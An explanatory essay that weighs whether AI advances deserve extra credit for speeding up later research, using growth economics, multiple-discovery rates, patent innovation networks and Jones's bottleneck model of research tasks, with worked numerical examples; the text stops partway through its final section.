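# Do AI breakthroughs matter more than other breakthroughs because they speed up later research?

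## The argument and the ideas behind it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as translating a text, proving a theorem or predicting how a molecule will behave. Scientists increasingly use these systems in research. On one view, an advance in AI is worth more than a comparable advance in medicine, energy or physics, because it hastens the development of AI systems that will speed up discovery in all of those fields. For example, an AI system that could do a pharmacologist's work might help find dozens of drugs, while a new cancer drug treats one kind of cancer. The system's builders would have some claim to credit for each drug it helped find.

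The reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Research produces most of the lasting gains in health, living standards and understanding.
2. AI systems can do a growing share of the work of research.
3. An advance in AI brings forward the arrival of more capable AI researchers, meaning AI systems that do research.
4. So part of the value of later discoveries, in every field, belongs to that advance.

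The premise about research draws on a standard result in the economics of growth. An invention's direct effect is limited, however many people adopt it. Output per hour grows faster while adoption spreads, and then growth falls back to its old trend. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) takes this result from the economist Robert Solow's 1956 growth model. If every invention works this way, lasting growth needs a steady supply of new ones, and research is the obvious source. The premise leaves out gains from schooling, peace or better government, so anyone who thinks those matter most will give the rest of the argument less weight.

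Research consists of many tasks, such as reading earlier papers, choosing a question, writing code, running an experiment and checking the result. The premise about AI's share of the work is only that machines will take on more of these tasks over time, not that they will take on all of them.

Bringing something forward means making it happen earlier than it otherwise would have. If a rival laboratory was a month behind with the same idea, the advance brought better AI researchers forward by about a month, so its share of the credit for later discoveries is small. The conclusion includes the word "part" for this reason, and because the people who run the experiments and those whose earlier findings they rely on also deserve credit.

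### Where the ideas come from

The economist Zvi Griliches supplied the central idea in a study of American corn. To make hybrid corn, breeders self-pollinate plants for four or more years to produce "inbred lines", which are weak. They then cross two unrelated lines, which restores the plants' vigour, and some of the offspring do much better than the original varieties. The botanist George Shull suggested this approach in 1908, but the seed had to grow on the weak inbred plants and cost too much to sell. Ten years later, Donald Jones of the Connecticut Agricultural Experiment Station avoided this problem by crossing two hybrids with each other.

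Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, called the crop "an invention of a method of inventing". No single hybrid suited the whole country, so breeders had to develop new ones for each area. Iowa farmers planted 6 per cent of their corn acreage with hybrid seed in 1935 and 90 per cent in 1940. Good hybrids for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s, more than a decade after the Corn Belt got its own, according to *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches 1960). The method's value therefore came through a long run of later inventions, each of which took further work, and it came first where seed companies expected the largest profits.

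Economists now use "method of invention" for an invention used mainly to make further inventions easier, such as a research instrument or technique. Darby and Zucker give two more examples in *Grilichesian Breakthroughs*. Recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources, made biotechnology possible. Scanning probe microscopy, which maps a surface by moving a very fine tip across it, did much the same for nanotechnology. Darby and Zucker link such inventions to periods of productivity growth far above average.

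In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician Irving John Good (1965) imagined a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Hybrid corn, by contrast, did nothing to help anyone find the next method of breeding. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to explain how people could control it. An earlier estimate had put the economist John Maynard Keynes's value to the world at £100 billion or more. Good proposed a million times that sum for the machine, a "megakeynes", but allowed that "the sign is uncertain", meaning the value could be negative. The numbered argument requires much less than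 Good's scenario, in which machines take over invention altogether, and would still have force if AI only ever did half of the research.

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2018) applied Griliches's phrase to deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. They started by observing that problems of classification and prediction slow research in many fields. A drug company, for example, needs to predict which of a huge number of molecules will act on a given target, and a pesticide maker has a similar problem. The startup Atomwise trained neural networks to make these predictions for drugs, then applied the approach to pesticides. No new drug found this way had reached the market when they wrote the paper, but Cockburn, Henderson and Stern thought that AI's effect on research might eventually outweigh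 its direct effect on the economy.

Cockburn and colleagues examined AI papers and patents from 1990 to 2015 and found a marked turn towards applied work in deep learning and related methods after 2009. This is evidence that scientists took up the tool, but not that they discovered more with it. Cockburn and colleagues also noted that the method yields little without large, detailed datasets, which companies have good commercial reasons to keep to themselves. The corn breeding that Griliches studied depended on local material in a similar way.

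They also argue that the makers of a research tool find it hard to collect much of its value, because that value appears later, in products that other people develop. Revenue is a poor guide to what a method of invention is worth, so the argument, including the word "belongs" in its conclusion, has to concern the gain to society as a whole.

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, based its business plan on this argument. In a conversation at Stanford published by McDowell (2026), he recalled the pitch to investors: "Step one: Solve intelligence. Step two: Use it to solve everything else." By "everything else" he meant science and medicine. Physics had been his favourite subject at school, but there were too many big questions for one lifetime. He chose a career in AI because a tool that helped the best scientists in every field seemed a way to work on all of them.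 Since he was looking back on a plan that had gone well, his account is better evidence of his motive than of the argument's premises.

### Light bulb, dynamo and microscope

Griliches's category is one of three that Baily and colleagues use to place AI among earlier inventions. They sort inventions by how productivity (output per hour of work) changes after people adopt them.

The light bulb is an example of an invention with a one-off effect. Cheap electric light let people see their work better and have fewer accidents, and the gain was large because nearly every job needs light. But once every workplace had bulbs, they brought no further gain. Suppose such an invention raises output per hour by 5 per cent and takes ten years to spread. Annual growth is about half a percentage point higher for those ten years and then returns to its earlier rate, while output per hour stays 5 per cent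 higher permanently.

The dynamo, which turns mechanical power into electricity, kept producing gains. Wires and electric motors wasted less energy than the belts that had driven factory machinery. They also let owners rearrange the factory floor, which brought a second round of savings. Economists call the dynamo a general-purpose technology because people use it across most of the economy, it keeps improving, and it prompts many follow-on inventions. Baily and colleagues describe the result as a series of overlapping light-bulb effects that keep growth high for longer.

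They give the compound microscope as an example of a method of invention, which mainly affects research itself. By making research cheaper, such a method increases the rate of invention, and they expect a sustained rise in productivity growth to follow.

The categories describe how an invention is used, so one invention can fall under several. Cockburn and colleagues point out that the same optical lenses went into spectacles, which helped people directly, and into microscopes and telescopes, which opened new fields of science. Even the light bulb prompted further inventions, because the demand for lighting led to central power stations.

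Baily and colleagues class generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or computer code, as both a general-purpose technology and a method of invention. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026), an updated version of their study, lists ways generative AI can help researchers. Generative AI can fill in the damaged parts of an astronomical image, find patterns in large bodies of text, draft a grant application, or support a "digital twin", a computer copy of a real system on which researchers can try things out. Baily, Byrne and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. They also note that earlier forms of machine learning already contribute to today's rate of growth, though their effect may be fading. Generative AI would have to match that contribution just to keep growth where it is.

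### General AI and AI for one field

Methods of invention also differ in how many fields they affect. Cockburn and colleagues give the OncoMouse, a mouse genetically engineered for medical research, as an example of a narrow one. It changed how biomedical researchers work but has no obvious bearing on computing, energy or aerospace.

Many AI systems resemble the OncoMouse in this respect. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, is a tool for biologists and medical researchers. Hassabis chose the problem because so much else in biology depended on it, and AlphaFold may deserve a great deal of credit for what biologists do with it. But like a microscope, it helps only the fields that use it, and a better version would do little to help someone studying bridges.

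The transformer, by contrast, led to today's large language models, which people use in almost every discipline. Introduced in 2017, it is a neural network design that weighs each piece of a text against the others to determine which matter most. The premise about bringing AI researchers closer concerns advances of this second kind, which raise the ability of AI systems in many fields at once.

Some AI breakthroughs are borderline cases. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016, could only play Go. Yet in the conversation that McDowell published, Hassabis describes protein folding as a closely analogous problem to which DeepMind applied some of the same approaches. The argument also applies to some kinds of AI more than others. Cockburn and colleagues judged in 2018 that robotics had little potential to change how people invent things, and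 that work on symbolic systems, which reason by explicit logical rules, had stalled.

### The idea production function

Economists express the link between research and progress in a formula that they call the idea production function. In its simplest form it reads:

**rate of progress = constant × research input × knowledge^(1 − β)**

The *rate of progress* is the amount of new knowledge that a field adds in a year. *Research input* is the work that goes into finding it, including research done by AI systems. The *constant* is how much a given amount of work yields, so better instruments and techniques raise it. *Knowledge* is everything the field has accumulated. Economists cannot count ideas directly, so they usually measure the level of technology or productivity instead. *β* (beta) is the strength of diminishing returns, or how quickly progress gets harder as knowledge grows. Some authors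 write φ (phi) for 1 − β, so a high φ means weak diminishing returns.

The effect of β is easiest to see by letting a field's knowledge double while its research input stays the same.

| β | φ | New knowledge per year, compared with before | Percentage growth per year, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 times | the same |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times |
| 1 | 0 | the same | half |
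| 2 | −1 | half | a quarter |

If β were below zero, progress would get easier as knowledge accumulated, and this would lead to explosive growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising.

Suppose AI doubles the research input in a field that has 1,000 units of knowledge and adds 20 a year, a growth rate of 2 per cent. If β is 1, the field now adds 40 units a year, and growth rises to 4 per cent. After 25 years it has 2,000 units, which would otherwise have taken 50 years, but 40 units are then only 2 per cent of the total, so growth is back at its original rate. If β is 0, growth stays at 4 per cent. A single improvement therefore produces the sustained rise in growth that Baily and colleagues expect from a method of invention only if β is 0. If β is higher, growth stays up only if research input or the method itself keeps improving, which is why it matters whether AI is also a general-purpose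 technology.

The formula also implies that ordinary discoveries, like AI advances, can speed up later research. An ordinary discovery adds to knowledge, and as long as β is below 1, more knowledge means more progress each year. If β is 0.5, a discovery that enlarges a field's knowledge by 1 per cent raises its later yearly progress by about 0.5 per cent. An AI advance that adds 1 per cent to research input raises yearly progress by the full 1 per cent, and may do so in many fields at once. The two differ in how much they speed up later research, although a 1 per cent gain in knowledge and a 1 per cent gain in research input may not be advances of the same size.

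The argument could fail at several steps. There may be no fair way to judge whether an advance in AI and an advance in biology are comparable, or to estimate how much later someone else would have made the AI advance. Multiplying by research input counts an hour of machine work the same as any other hour, but slow experiments or clinical trials might limit the pace of research no matter how much thinking the machines do. Diminishing returns could soon end a speed-up. Discoveries might pile up faster than companies, hospitals and regulators can use them. Faster research could also bring forward dangerous inventions along with helpful ones, making the overall effect, whose sign Good left open, negative.

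## How to compare a discovery in AI with one in another field

If a chemist finds a new catalyst this year, another chemist might well have found it two years later anyway. If so, the first chemist's contribution is two extra years of using it. Comparing an advance in AI with one in medicine therefore has to start with how much sooner each one came than it otherwise would have.

### How soon someone else would have got there

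Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz developed calculus separately. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied for patents on the telephone at almost the same time. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 such cases, now known as "multiples". In *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961), the sociologist Robert Merton proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". On this view, the discoveries that need explaining are those that only one person ever makes. *Classics in Historiography of Science* gives the example of Henry Cavendish. Many of his findings remained unknown after his death, and other scientists rediscovered them.

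The timing of a discovery can still vary. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, pointed out that historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others tried and failed. If a funder cuts the number of teams working on a problem, a solution that looked inevitable may not come for a long time. Merton also allowed for genius, arguing that other scientists would eventually have made a genius's discoveries, but that it would have taken a group of them.

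Famous cases cannot show how often people make the same discovery independently. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy reviewed studies that tried to measure this, and the rates are low. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 per cent said that someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on, which implies about 2.5 per cent over a whole project. Structural biologists deposit each protein model in a shared database before they publish, so the database shows when two teams have worked on the same protein, which happened for 2.9 per cent of proteins. If the chance that someone else makes a given discovery is 2 to 3 per cent a year, then more likely than not, nobody else will make it within 20 years.

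But important problems attract more people. The most popular group of closely related proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy therefore also tries raising the yearly chance of discovery from 2.5 to 10 per cent. The average wait then falls from 40 years to ten, and the probability of going 20 years without the discovery falls to 12 per cent. Long delays are most likely for discoveries whose importance nobody can see beforehand.

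Several large companies pursue similar goals in AI and follow each other's results closely. If one of them missed an improvement that all of them expect, another would probably find it within months. An idea that none of them expects could take years longer to appear without its original discoverer. As more people accept that AI advances are valuable, more of them work on AI, and each makes less difference to when a discovery happens. This is one consideration against the claim that AI breakthroughs matter more than others.

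### Bostrom on the Fields Medal

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the same reasoning to ask which problems people should work on. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he describes a discovery as making information available earlier than it otherwise would have been. The discovery's value is the value of having the information during that extra time, which may be small even if the information itself is very valuable.

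Bostrom repeats a colleague's remark that a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows that its winner was able to do something important but did not do it. Bostrom calls this harsh but sees some truth in it. If other mathematicians would soon have proved the same theorem, the proof probably did little for the world, however difficult it was. He adds that having a result slightly sooner can matter a lot if people put it to practical use at once. It can also matter if other researchers immediately use it in work that is itself important and urgent.

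Nick Bostrom infers that people could leave some of the eternal questions in philosophy and mathematics to more competent successors, and that for now they should try to make it more likely that such successors will exist. If a theorem would take human mathematicians another 30 years, but AI systems able to prove it will arrive in ten, proving it today brings it forward by only ten years. If AI systems would also find a cure in ten years, finding it today gains the same ten years, but patients would otherwise die during that time, whereas few people need the theorem sooner.

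The inference depends on how easily people can change jobs. A gifted number theorist may have no talent for the more urgent problem, in which case giving up number theory achieves little. It is also not always clear in advance which theorems will be useful. Bostrom's advice also differs from a plan to build AI as fast as possible, because he wants to raise the chance that the successors are competent, as well as to have them sooner.

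### A cure against an AI advance

Suppose a medical discovery brings one cure forward by three years. Suppose also that an AI advance makes all research 10 per cent faster, but that a rival laboratory would have made the same advance six months later.

For those six months, research goes 10 per cent faster than it otherwise would have. After that, the rival's version would have made research just as fast anyway. This leaves research 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 years ahead, or about 18 days. Every later discovery comes about 18 days sooner, except those due within the first six months, which gain less.

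The exact figure is a little lower, because at the new speed researchers get through 18 days' worth of the old work in about 17 days. For a speed multiplier *m* and a rival's delay *d*, the formula is:

**time brought forward = d × (1 − 1/m)**

The strength of diminishing returns doesn't affect the head start. In the idea production function, a field's knowledge depends on the total research input it has received, and the world without the advance reaches each total 17 days later. The formula assumes that research input is otherwise constant. If the number of researchers grows every year, the head start shrinks, because a larger workforce makes up the missing work in less time.

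Bringing one cure forward by three years is worth as much as bringing 66 equally valuable discoveries forward by 17 days each. The table shows how far the AI advance brings each later discovery forward at other speeds and delays. The number in brackets is how many discoveries as valuable as the cure it must bring forward to be worth as much.

| Speed multiplier | Rival one month behind | Rival six months behind | Rival three years behind |
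|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3 days (396) | 17 days (66) | 100 days (11) |
| 1.5 | 10 days (108) | 61 days (18) | 1 year (3) |
| 2 | 15 days (72) | 91 days (12) | 1.5 years (2) |
| 10 | 27 days (40) | 164 days (7) | 2.7 years (just over 1) |

The time brought forward is proportional to the rival's delay. A higher multiplier also increases it, but 1 − 1/*m* is always less than 1, so no advance can bring anything forward by more than the rival's delay.

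The more fields an AI advance helps, the sooner those 66 discoveries accumulate. Suppose each field produces one discovery as valuable as the cure every five years. An AI advance that helps only one field would take 330 years to match the cure's value. If it helps 20 fields, they produce four such discoveries a year, and it matches the cure in about 17 years. With 100 fields, it takes just over three years.

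This comparison treats a benefit in 300 years as equal to one today. If people discount later benefits by 5 per cent a year, an endless stream of four discoveries a year is worth the same as 80 discoveries today, so the AI advance that reaches 20 fields is still worth slightly more than the other discovery. The stream from a single field is worth four discoveries today, so an advance confined to that field is worth less than the other discovery, even when all its later benefits are counted.

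The result also depends heavily on how much later someone else would have found the cure. If nobody else was pursuing the idea behind it, and the chance of rediscovery was 2.5 per cent each year, the average wait would have been 40 years instead of three. The AI advance would then need to bring forward 880 comparable discoveries. A surprising discovery in medicine can therefore easily be worth more than an expected one in AI.

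The answer also depends on whether we are comparing two discoveries or two fields. A laboratory may be only six months ahead of its rivals, in which case its discovery would have come about six months later without it. But if everyone had stopped working on AI for five years, progress in AI would have come about five years later. The argument that AI speeds up later research is therefore a stronger reason to value AI research as a whole than to value any one laboratory's contribution.

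### How discoveries in one field help others

The example is unfair to medicine because it leaves out any effect the cure has on later research. Biologists learn about a disease from a drug that works, and chemists may learn how to make similar molecules. Economists compare such effects using an innovation network, which maps how heavily research in each field relies on earlier work in every other field.

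Researchers usually map how inventions build on one another by using patents, which list the earlier inventions they draw on. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr (2016), in *Innovation Network*, studied the network of American patents. Liu and Ma (2024), in *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation*, extended the work to other countries and asked how a society should divide its researchers among fields.

Their measure of a field's importance to the network is its centrality. A field is central if many other fields draw on it, and more so if those fields are central themselves. The definition sounds circular, but a small example shows how to calculate it. Suppose there are three fields, and their patents cite earlier work in these proportions (the numbers are invented):

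| Patents in | cite computing | cite biology | cite medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Biology | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Medicine | 20% | 50% | 30% |

We first give each field a third of the credit, then pass each field's credit on to the fields that its patents cite, in the proportions shown in the table. After this first pass, computing has 43 per cent of the credit, biology 37 and medicine 20. After a second pass, computing has 50 per cent, and after many more the shares settle at 57 per cent for computing, 27 for biology and 16 for medicine. These final shares, which another pass would leave unchanged, are the fields' centralities. Together they form the table's dominant left eigenvector.

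In the model that Liu and Ma use, dividing researchers in proportion to centrality produces the fastest long-run growth. It is not always the best division, because people also want better food, clothes and medicines soon. A planner acting for everyone would count the benefits like this:

**value of research in a field = direct benefit + w × benefit one step away + w² × benefit two steps away + …**

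A step links one field to another that draws on it. The weight *w* is 1/(1 + ρ/λ), where ρ (rho) is the yearly discount rate and λ (lambda) measures how quickly new inventions add to a field's knowledge. For a patient planner, ρ is low and *w* is close to 1, so distant benefits count almost fully. An impatient planner, with a high ρ, funds whatever consumers want now.

Liu and Ma illustrate this with a chain of three fields, which one could think of as instruments, biology and drugs. Research on drugs draws only on biology, research in biology draws only on instruments, and research on instruments draws only on itself. Consumers value all three equally. The best division of researchers is then:

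| ρ/λ | Instruments | Biology | Drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely high (only the present counts) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 58% | 25% | 17% |
| 0.29 | 79% | 13% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 6% | 3% |

The ratio of instrument researchers to drug researchers rises from 3.5 to about 30 as ρ/λ falls from 1 to 0.1. The row for 0.29 uses the values that Liu and Ma chose for real economies. They set the discount rate, ρ, at 5 per cent, and they set λ at 0.17 because they found that the effect of earlier patents on new ones halves about every four years. With these values, each further step counts for 77 per cent as much as the one before.

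This is the economic case for caring about AI's effect on other fields, and it applies to any research that other research builds on. Two reasonable people could agree on every fact about how research works and still disagree about what to fund. Someone who gives great weight to patients alive today will fund more drug research than someone who gives equal weight to people a century from now.

### What the patent data show

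Liu and Ma built their network from more than 36 million patents, covering 1976 to 2020 and over 40 patent authorities, and sorted them into 131 technology classes. The most central class is medical and veterinary science, followed by computing, basic electric elements (which include semiconductors), electric communication, and measuring and testing. Centrality is so uneven that, to maximise growth, the top class should get about ten times as many researchers as the 20th and 30 times as many as the 50th.

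Liu and Ma find that, in American data, earlier patents in a field predict later patents in the fields that cite it, but not the reverse. If two fields were linked only because the same economic boom lifted both, patents in each would predict later patents in the other. The link also appears when Liu and Ma use only the changes in patenting that result from changes in how research is taxed.

The ranking does not put computing ahead of medicine, so it does not directly support the claim that AI matters more. But centrality describes a whole class, and a class with many patents tends to attract many citations. The value of one more researcher depends on how well funded the field already is. In the model, this value is proportional to the field's ideal share of research funding divided by its actual share. American semiconductor research gets about 55 per cent of its ideal share, so an extra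 researcher there adds about 1.8 times as much as one in a field with the right funding. Computing ranks sixth when the 30 largest American classes are ordered from most overfunded to most underfunded. On these figures, there was a better case for more chip research than for more computing research.

Liu and Ma estimate that the best division of research spending would benefit Americans as much as a permanent 8 per cent rise in consumption. For Japan and China the figure is a little under 6 per cent. This is the gain from moving the existing budget between all the classes, so it is not an estimate of what AI research is worth. The direction of the result is more reliable than its size, which depends on assumptions such as how much productivity rises when knowledge does. The summary of an earlier version, Liu and Ma (2021), gave a gain of more than 19.6 per cent for the United States just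 from matching Japan's efficiency.

A country that relies on foreign knowledge has less reason to fund central fields itself. About 70 per cent of the citations in American patents are to other American patents, but in Germany, South Korea and China the domestic share is well below half. A planner who wanted to benefit only Germans would therefore spend less on central fields than one who wanted to benefit everyone. The argument about AI concerns benefits in any country, so worldwide benefits are a better basis for comparing AI discoveries with others.

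### What patent citations miss

Patents cite earlier inventions, but usually not the tools the inventor used. A chemist who uses a neural network to find a molecule will cite similar molecules, but may have no reason to cite the network. The same goes for microscopes and computers. Citations therefore probably understate the importance of methods of invention, including AI.

Many advances in AI also appear as papers or free software without a patent. The computing class combines AI with every other kind of computing. For their main results, Liu and Ma used a network of patents from 2000 to 2009, before most of the turn towards deep learning that Cockburn and colleagues documented. Liu and Ma's figures on research spending come from companies and leave out universities and government laboratories.

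Liu and Ma acknowledge that citations are an imperfect measure. They repeated the analysis with more weight on heavily cited patents, and again after adding random errors, and the best division of researchers hardly changed. These checks show that scattered mistakes matter little, but the checks cannot correct for a type of influence that patents rarely record.

The model also assumes that the links between fields don't change. Liu and Ma show that their formula still works approximately when the links change, as long as the economy stays close to its earlier path. AI that did much of the research in every field would move the economy further from that path than the approximation allows.

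The main version of the model lets growth continue forever with a constant number of researchers. Liu and Ma also work out a version in which ideas get harder to find as knowledge grows. In that version, benefits several steps away count for less. When the effect is moderately strong, the best share for instruments in the chain of three fields falls from 79 to 54 per cent, which is still the largest share.

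### Chips, instruments, schools and journals

If AI deserves extra credit for speeding up research, so does anything else that speeds up research. Applying the argument to other examples shows how much of it is specific to AI.

**Chips and computing.** Researchers in nearly every field use computers, and engineers use computers to design better chips. Modern AI depends on chips, so a chip designer could fairly claim credit for everything AI discovers, but that credit overlaps with other people's. If a drug required a new chip, a new AI system and a skilled biologist, giving each full credit would count the drug three times. Computing also gives a reason for caution, because decades of cheaper calculation have sped up some parts of research far more than others.

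Some laboratory instruments serve many fields. Measuring and testing ranks fifth among Liu and Ma's classes, and optics ranks seventh. Others, like the OncoMouse, serve only one or two fields. A new instrument can also make an observation possible for the first time, which more thinking could not have done. When a field is short of data, a better telescope or microscope may speed up its discoveries more than a better AI system would.

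A school system that trains more scientists adds directly to research input. It can supply every field, and some of its graduates become teachers who train the next generation. In these ways, it is more like AI than a microscope is. It differs from AI mainly in time and cost, because training a scientist takes more than 20 years and has to be repeated for each new scientist.

Research institutions such as journals, conferences and funding bodies affect all fields at once, and when they fail, scientists can lose touch with each other's work. After the First World War broke out, scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late. Citations to the other side's work fell by 85 per cent and, according to Clancy, the two sides' research grew less similar. The Cold War had a similar effect. When Soviet science opened up, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet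 colleague about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years, and learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

A modest reform to a research institution can be worth more than a large AI advance that was about to happen anyway, if nobody else would have made the reform soon. Suppose a better way of awarding grants makes all research 1 per cent faster, and nobody else would have introduced it for another 20 years. By the same formula, it brings every later discovery forward by 72 days. The AI advance had ten times the effect on the speed of research, but a rival was six months behind, so it brought them forward by only 17 days. Companies race to improve AI because they can sell it, while few people stand to profit from a better grant system.

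### What AI adds

Earlier advances also sped up research, some of them in many fields. AI differs in combining three features that those advances had only separately or in part.

| | Can it do the researcher's own work? | Does it help most fields? | Does it help to improve itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and computing | Only calculation and similar tasks | Yes | Yes, in chip design |
| Laboratory instruments | No, people still choose and interpret the observations | Some do | Sometimes |
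| Education | Yes, by training more people | Yes | Yes, but over decades |
| Research institutions | No | Yes | Partly |
| AI | A growing share | Yes, if the system is general | Yes, when it does AI research |

A microscope makes a biologist more productive, but the number of biologists still limits how much biology gets done. An AI system that could do a researcher's whole job would remove that limit. If the world had ten million researchers, a tool that made each of them 10 per cent more productive would add the equivalent of one million more. Ten million copies of an AI researcher as good as a typical human one would double the total, and copying software takes far less time than training a person. The copies would still need computers, and laboratories for any experiments. If the system could do only half of a researcher's tasks, people would have to do the other half, so their number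 would still limit research, much as it does with a microscope.

An AI advance that helps many fields matters more because it contributes to more later discoveries. In the worked example, with later benefits discounted, an AI advance that helped 20 fields eventually produced as much total benefit as the cure, but one that helped only one field never did. A general system can also apply methods from one field to another, which human specialists often fail to do because few of them read outside their own subject.

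In *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence*, Bostrom (2006) considers an extreme case of both features. He expects that a superintelligence, a machine of the kind Good imagined, "would be the most important invention ever made", because it would do research in every field with superhuman efficiency. But this is the value of the machine itself. An advance that leads towards it is worth only the benefit of having the machine sooner, which could be only weeks sooner.

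That limit still applies if the AI advance also speeds up AI research, so that each later advance comes sooner. The rival laboratory would have started the same process six months later, so the world with the advance can never be more than six months ahead, provided that events would otherwise have taken the same course.

Self-improvement can change how much happens in each day of the lead. In the example with 20 fields, there were four discoveries a year as valuable as the cure, and the AI advance took about 17 years to match the cure's value. If AI eventually made all research ten times as fast, there would be 40 such discoveries a year. Each would still come only 17 days sooner, but from then on it would take less than two years to make the 66 discoveries that the advance needs to match the cure.

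## Why faster AI does not speed up every field equally

Faster AI speeds up some fields more than others, although the comparison between a cure and an AI advance was based on an equal speedup for every field. Research in most fields combines work that a computer can do with work that it can't. A computer can finish a long calculation in seconds, but a cancer drug may take months to shrink a tumour, and someone has to treat the patients in the meantime. A mathematician therefore has more to gain from faster AI than a cancer researcher does.

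In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, builds a model for working out how much a field could gain from AI. The model describes how quickly a research team can make progress on a fixed budget, and how that speed changes as AI improves.

### Research as a set of tasks

Jones treats research as a set of tasks, each of which goes to a person or a machine. Machines include AI systems, but also microscopes, centrifuges and telescopes. The result that the team wants can be narrow, such as the shape of one protein, or as broad as a longer average life. His version of the idea production function is:

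**Ż = ζ × Z^φ × (average of r^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ)**

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Z | The outcome that the research improves, such as survival after a heart attack |
| Ż | The rate of progress, or how much Z improves in a year |
| ζ (zeta) | A constant |
| φ (phi) | 1 − β, which sets whether past progress makes further progress easier or harder |
| r | The output of a single task |
| θ (theta) | The bottleneck parameter, which sets how badly slow tasks hold back fast ones |
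| γ (gamma) | The automation share, or the fraction of tasks that machines do |
| m, x | A machine's productivity at its task, and how much machine time the team buys for it (r = m × x) |
| H, l | A person's productivity, which is the same for every task, and the labour that goes into the task (r = H × l) |
| M | The average of m across all the machine tasks |
| μ (mu), w | The price of machine time, and a researcher's wage |
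| D | The budget, which equals μ × all machine time + w × all labour |

A team uses a machine for a task only if the machine gets more done per dollar than a person would. Suppose a researcher checks ten results an hour for $50, and an AI system checks five an hour for $5. The AI system is slower, but it checks one result per dollar, compared with the researcher's 0.2, so the team uses the AI system. Jones assumes that the team divides its money among the tasks to make the fastest possible progress. The effect of AI then depends on how many tasks machines do (γ), how good they are at those tasks (M) and how strong the bottlenecks are (θ).

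### Why slow tasks dominate

The bracketed part of the formula is a generalised mean, which gives a different kind of average for each value of θ. Suppose a project has two equally important tasks, each with an output of 1, and AI raises one task's output to 100.

| θ | Kind of average | Average of 1 and 100 | Average of 1 and infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 50.5 | No limit |
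| 0 | Geometric mean | 10 | No limit |
| −0.5 | Between geometric and harmonic | 3.3 | 4 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 1.98 | 2 |
| −∞ | The smaller value | 1 | 1 |

The harmonic mean is the number of values divided by the sum of their reciprocals, which here is 2 ÷ (1/1 + 1/100). The fast task adds only 1/100 to the sum, so speeding it up further changes almost nothing. Each reciprocal can be thought of as the time a task takes. If a team needs a week to design an experiment and a week to run it, instant design still leaves a week of work, so faster design can at most double the project's speed.

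Computer scientists call this pattern Amdahl's law. The speed of a whole system is a weighted harmonic mean of the speeds of its parts. If a program spends a third of its running time on one step, removing that step makes the program 1.5 times as fast.

Many projects also fail if a single part fails. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2026) gives the example of a rocket with a thousand parts and no engine. He adds that 98 per cent is an excellent score in an exam, where right answers add up, but the other 2 per cent can ruin a research project. An AI system's average test score can therefore be a poor guide to how much it will speed up research.

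### The marginal returns to intelligence

In his worked cases, Jones sets θ at −1 and assumes that a third of research spending goes on machines, because American and international figures put the share going to labour at around two thirds. Suppose machines became infinitely good at all the tasks they do now, and people went on doing the rest. The speed multiplier would be:

**1 / (1 − 1/3)² = 2.25**

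Under Amdahl's law, removing a third of the work makes research only 1.5 times as fast. The model squares this figure, giving 2.25, because the team can also move its money. When θ is −1 and the team has divided its budget well, each task's share of the spending equals its share of the delay, so the tasks that cause a third of the delay also take a third of the budget. Perfect machines remove that delay and cost nothing per unit of work. The team can then spend its whole budget on people instead of two thirds of it, which makes the human tasks another 1.5 times as fast.

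Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed in 2024 talking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much being smarter helps with a given task. In Jones's model, a small improvement in machines speeds up research in proportion to their share of spending, so machines that are 1 per cent better make research about 0.33 per cent faster. As machines improve, their share of spending falls, and so does the return. Machines that are ten times better make research 1.7 times as fast, and machines that are a hundred times better make it 2.04 times as fast. By then machines take only about 5 per cent of the budget, so another 1 per cent improvement adds 0.05 per cent to research speed.

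Even these figures are calculated as if every research machine were AI. Better AI doesn't make a particle accelerator cheaper, and much of the spending that Jones counts under machines goes on buildings and materials. If AI does half of the machine tasks and becomes infinitely good at them, research speeds up by a factor of only 1.44.

### When AI takes over human tasks

AI can also take over tasks that people now do, which raises the automation share. For θ = −1, a single rule gives the speed multiplier when AI is infinitely good at everything it does:

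**highest speed multiplier = 1 / (share of today's spending that goes on tasks AI can't do)²**

If AI takes over a quarter of the human tasks, the remaining three quarters account for half of today's spending (¾ × ⅔), so the speed multiplier can be at most 4. If AI takes over 90 per cent, the remaining tenth accounts for only a fifteenth of today's spending, and the limit rises to 225.

Jones's limits of 4 and 225 again depend on machines doing every machine task perfectly, including the tasks done by microscopes. The last column of the table shows what the same rule gives if AI can do only half of the machine tasks.

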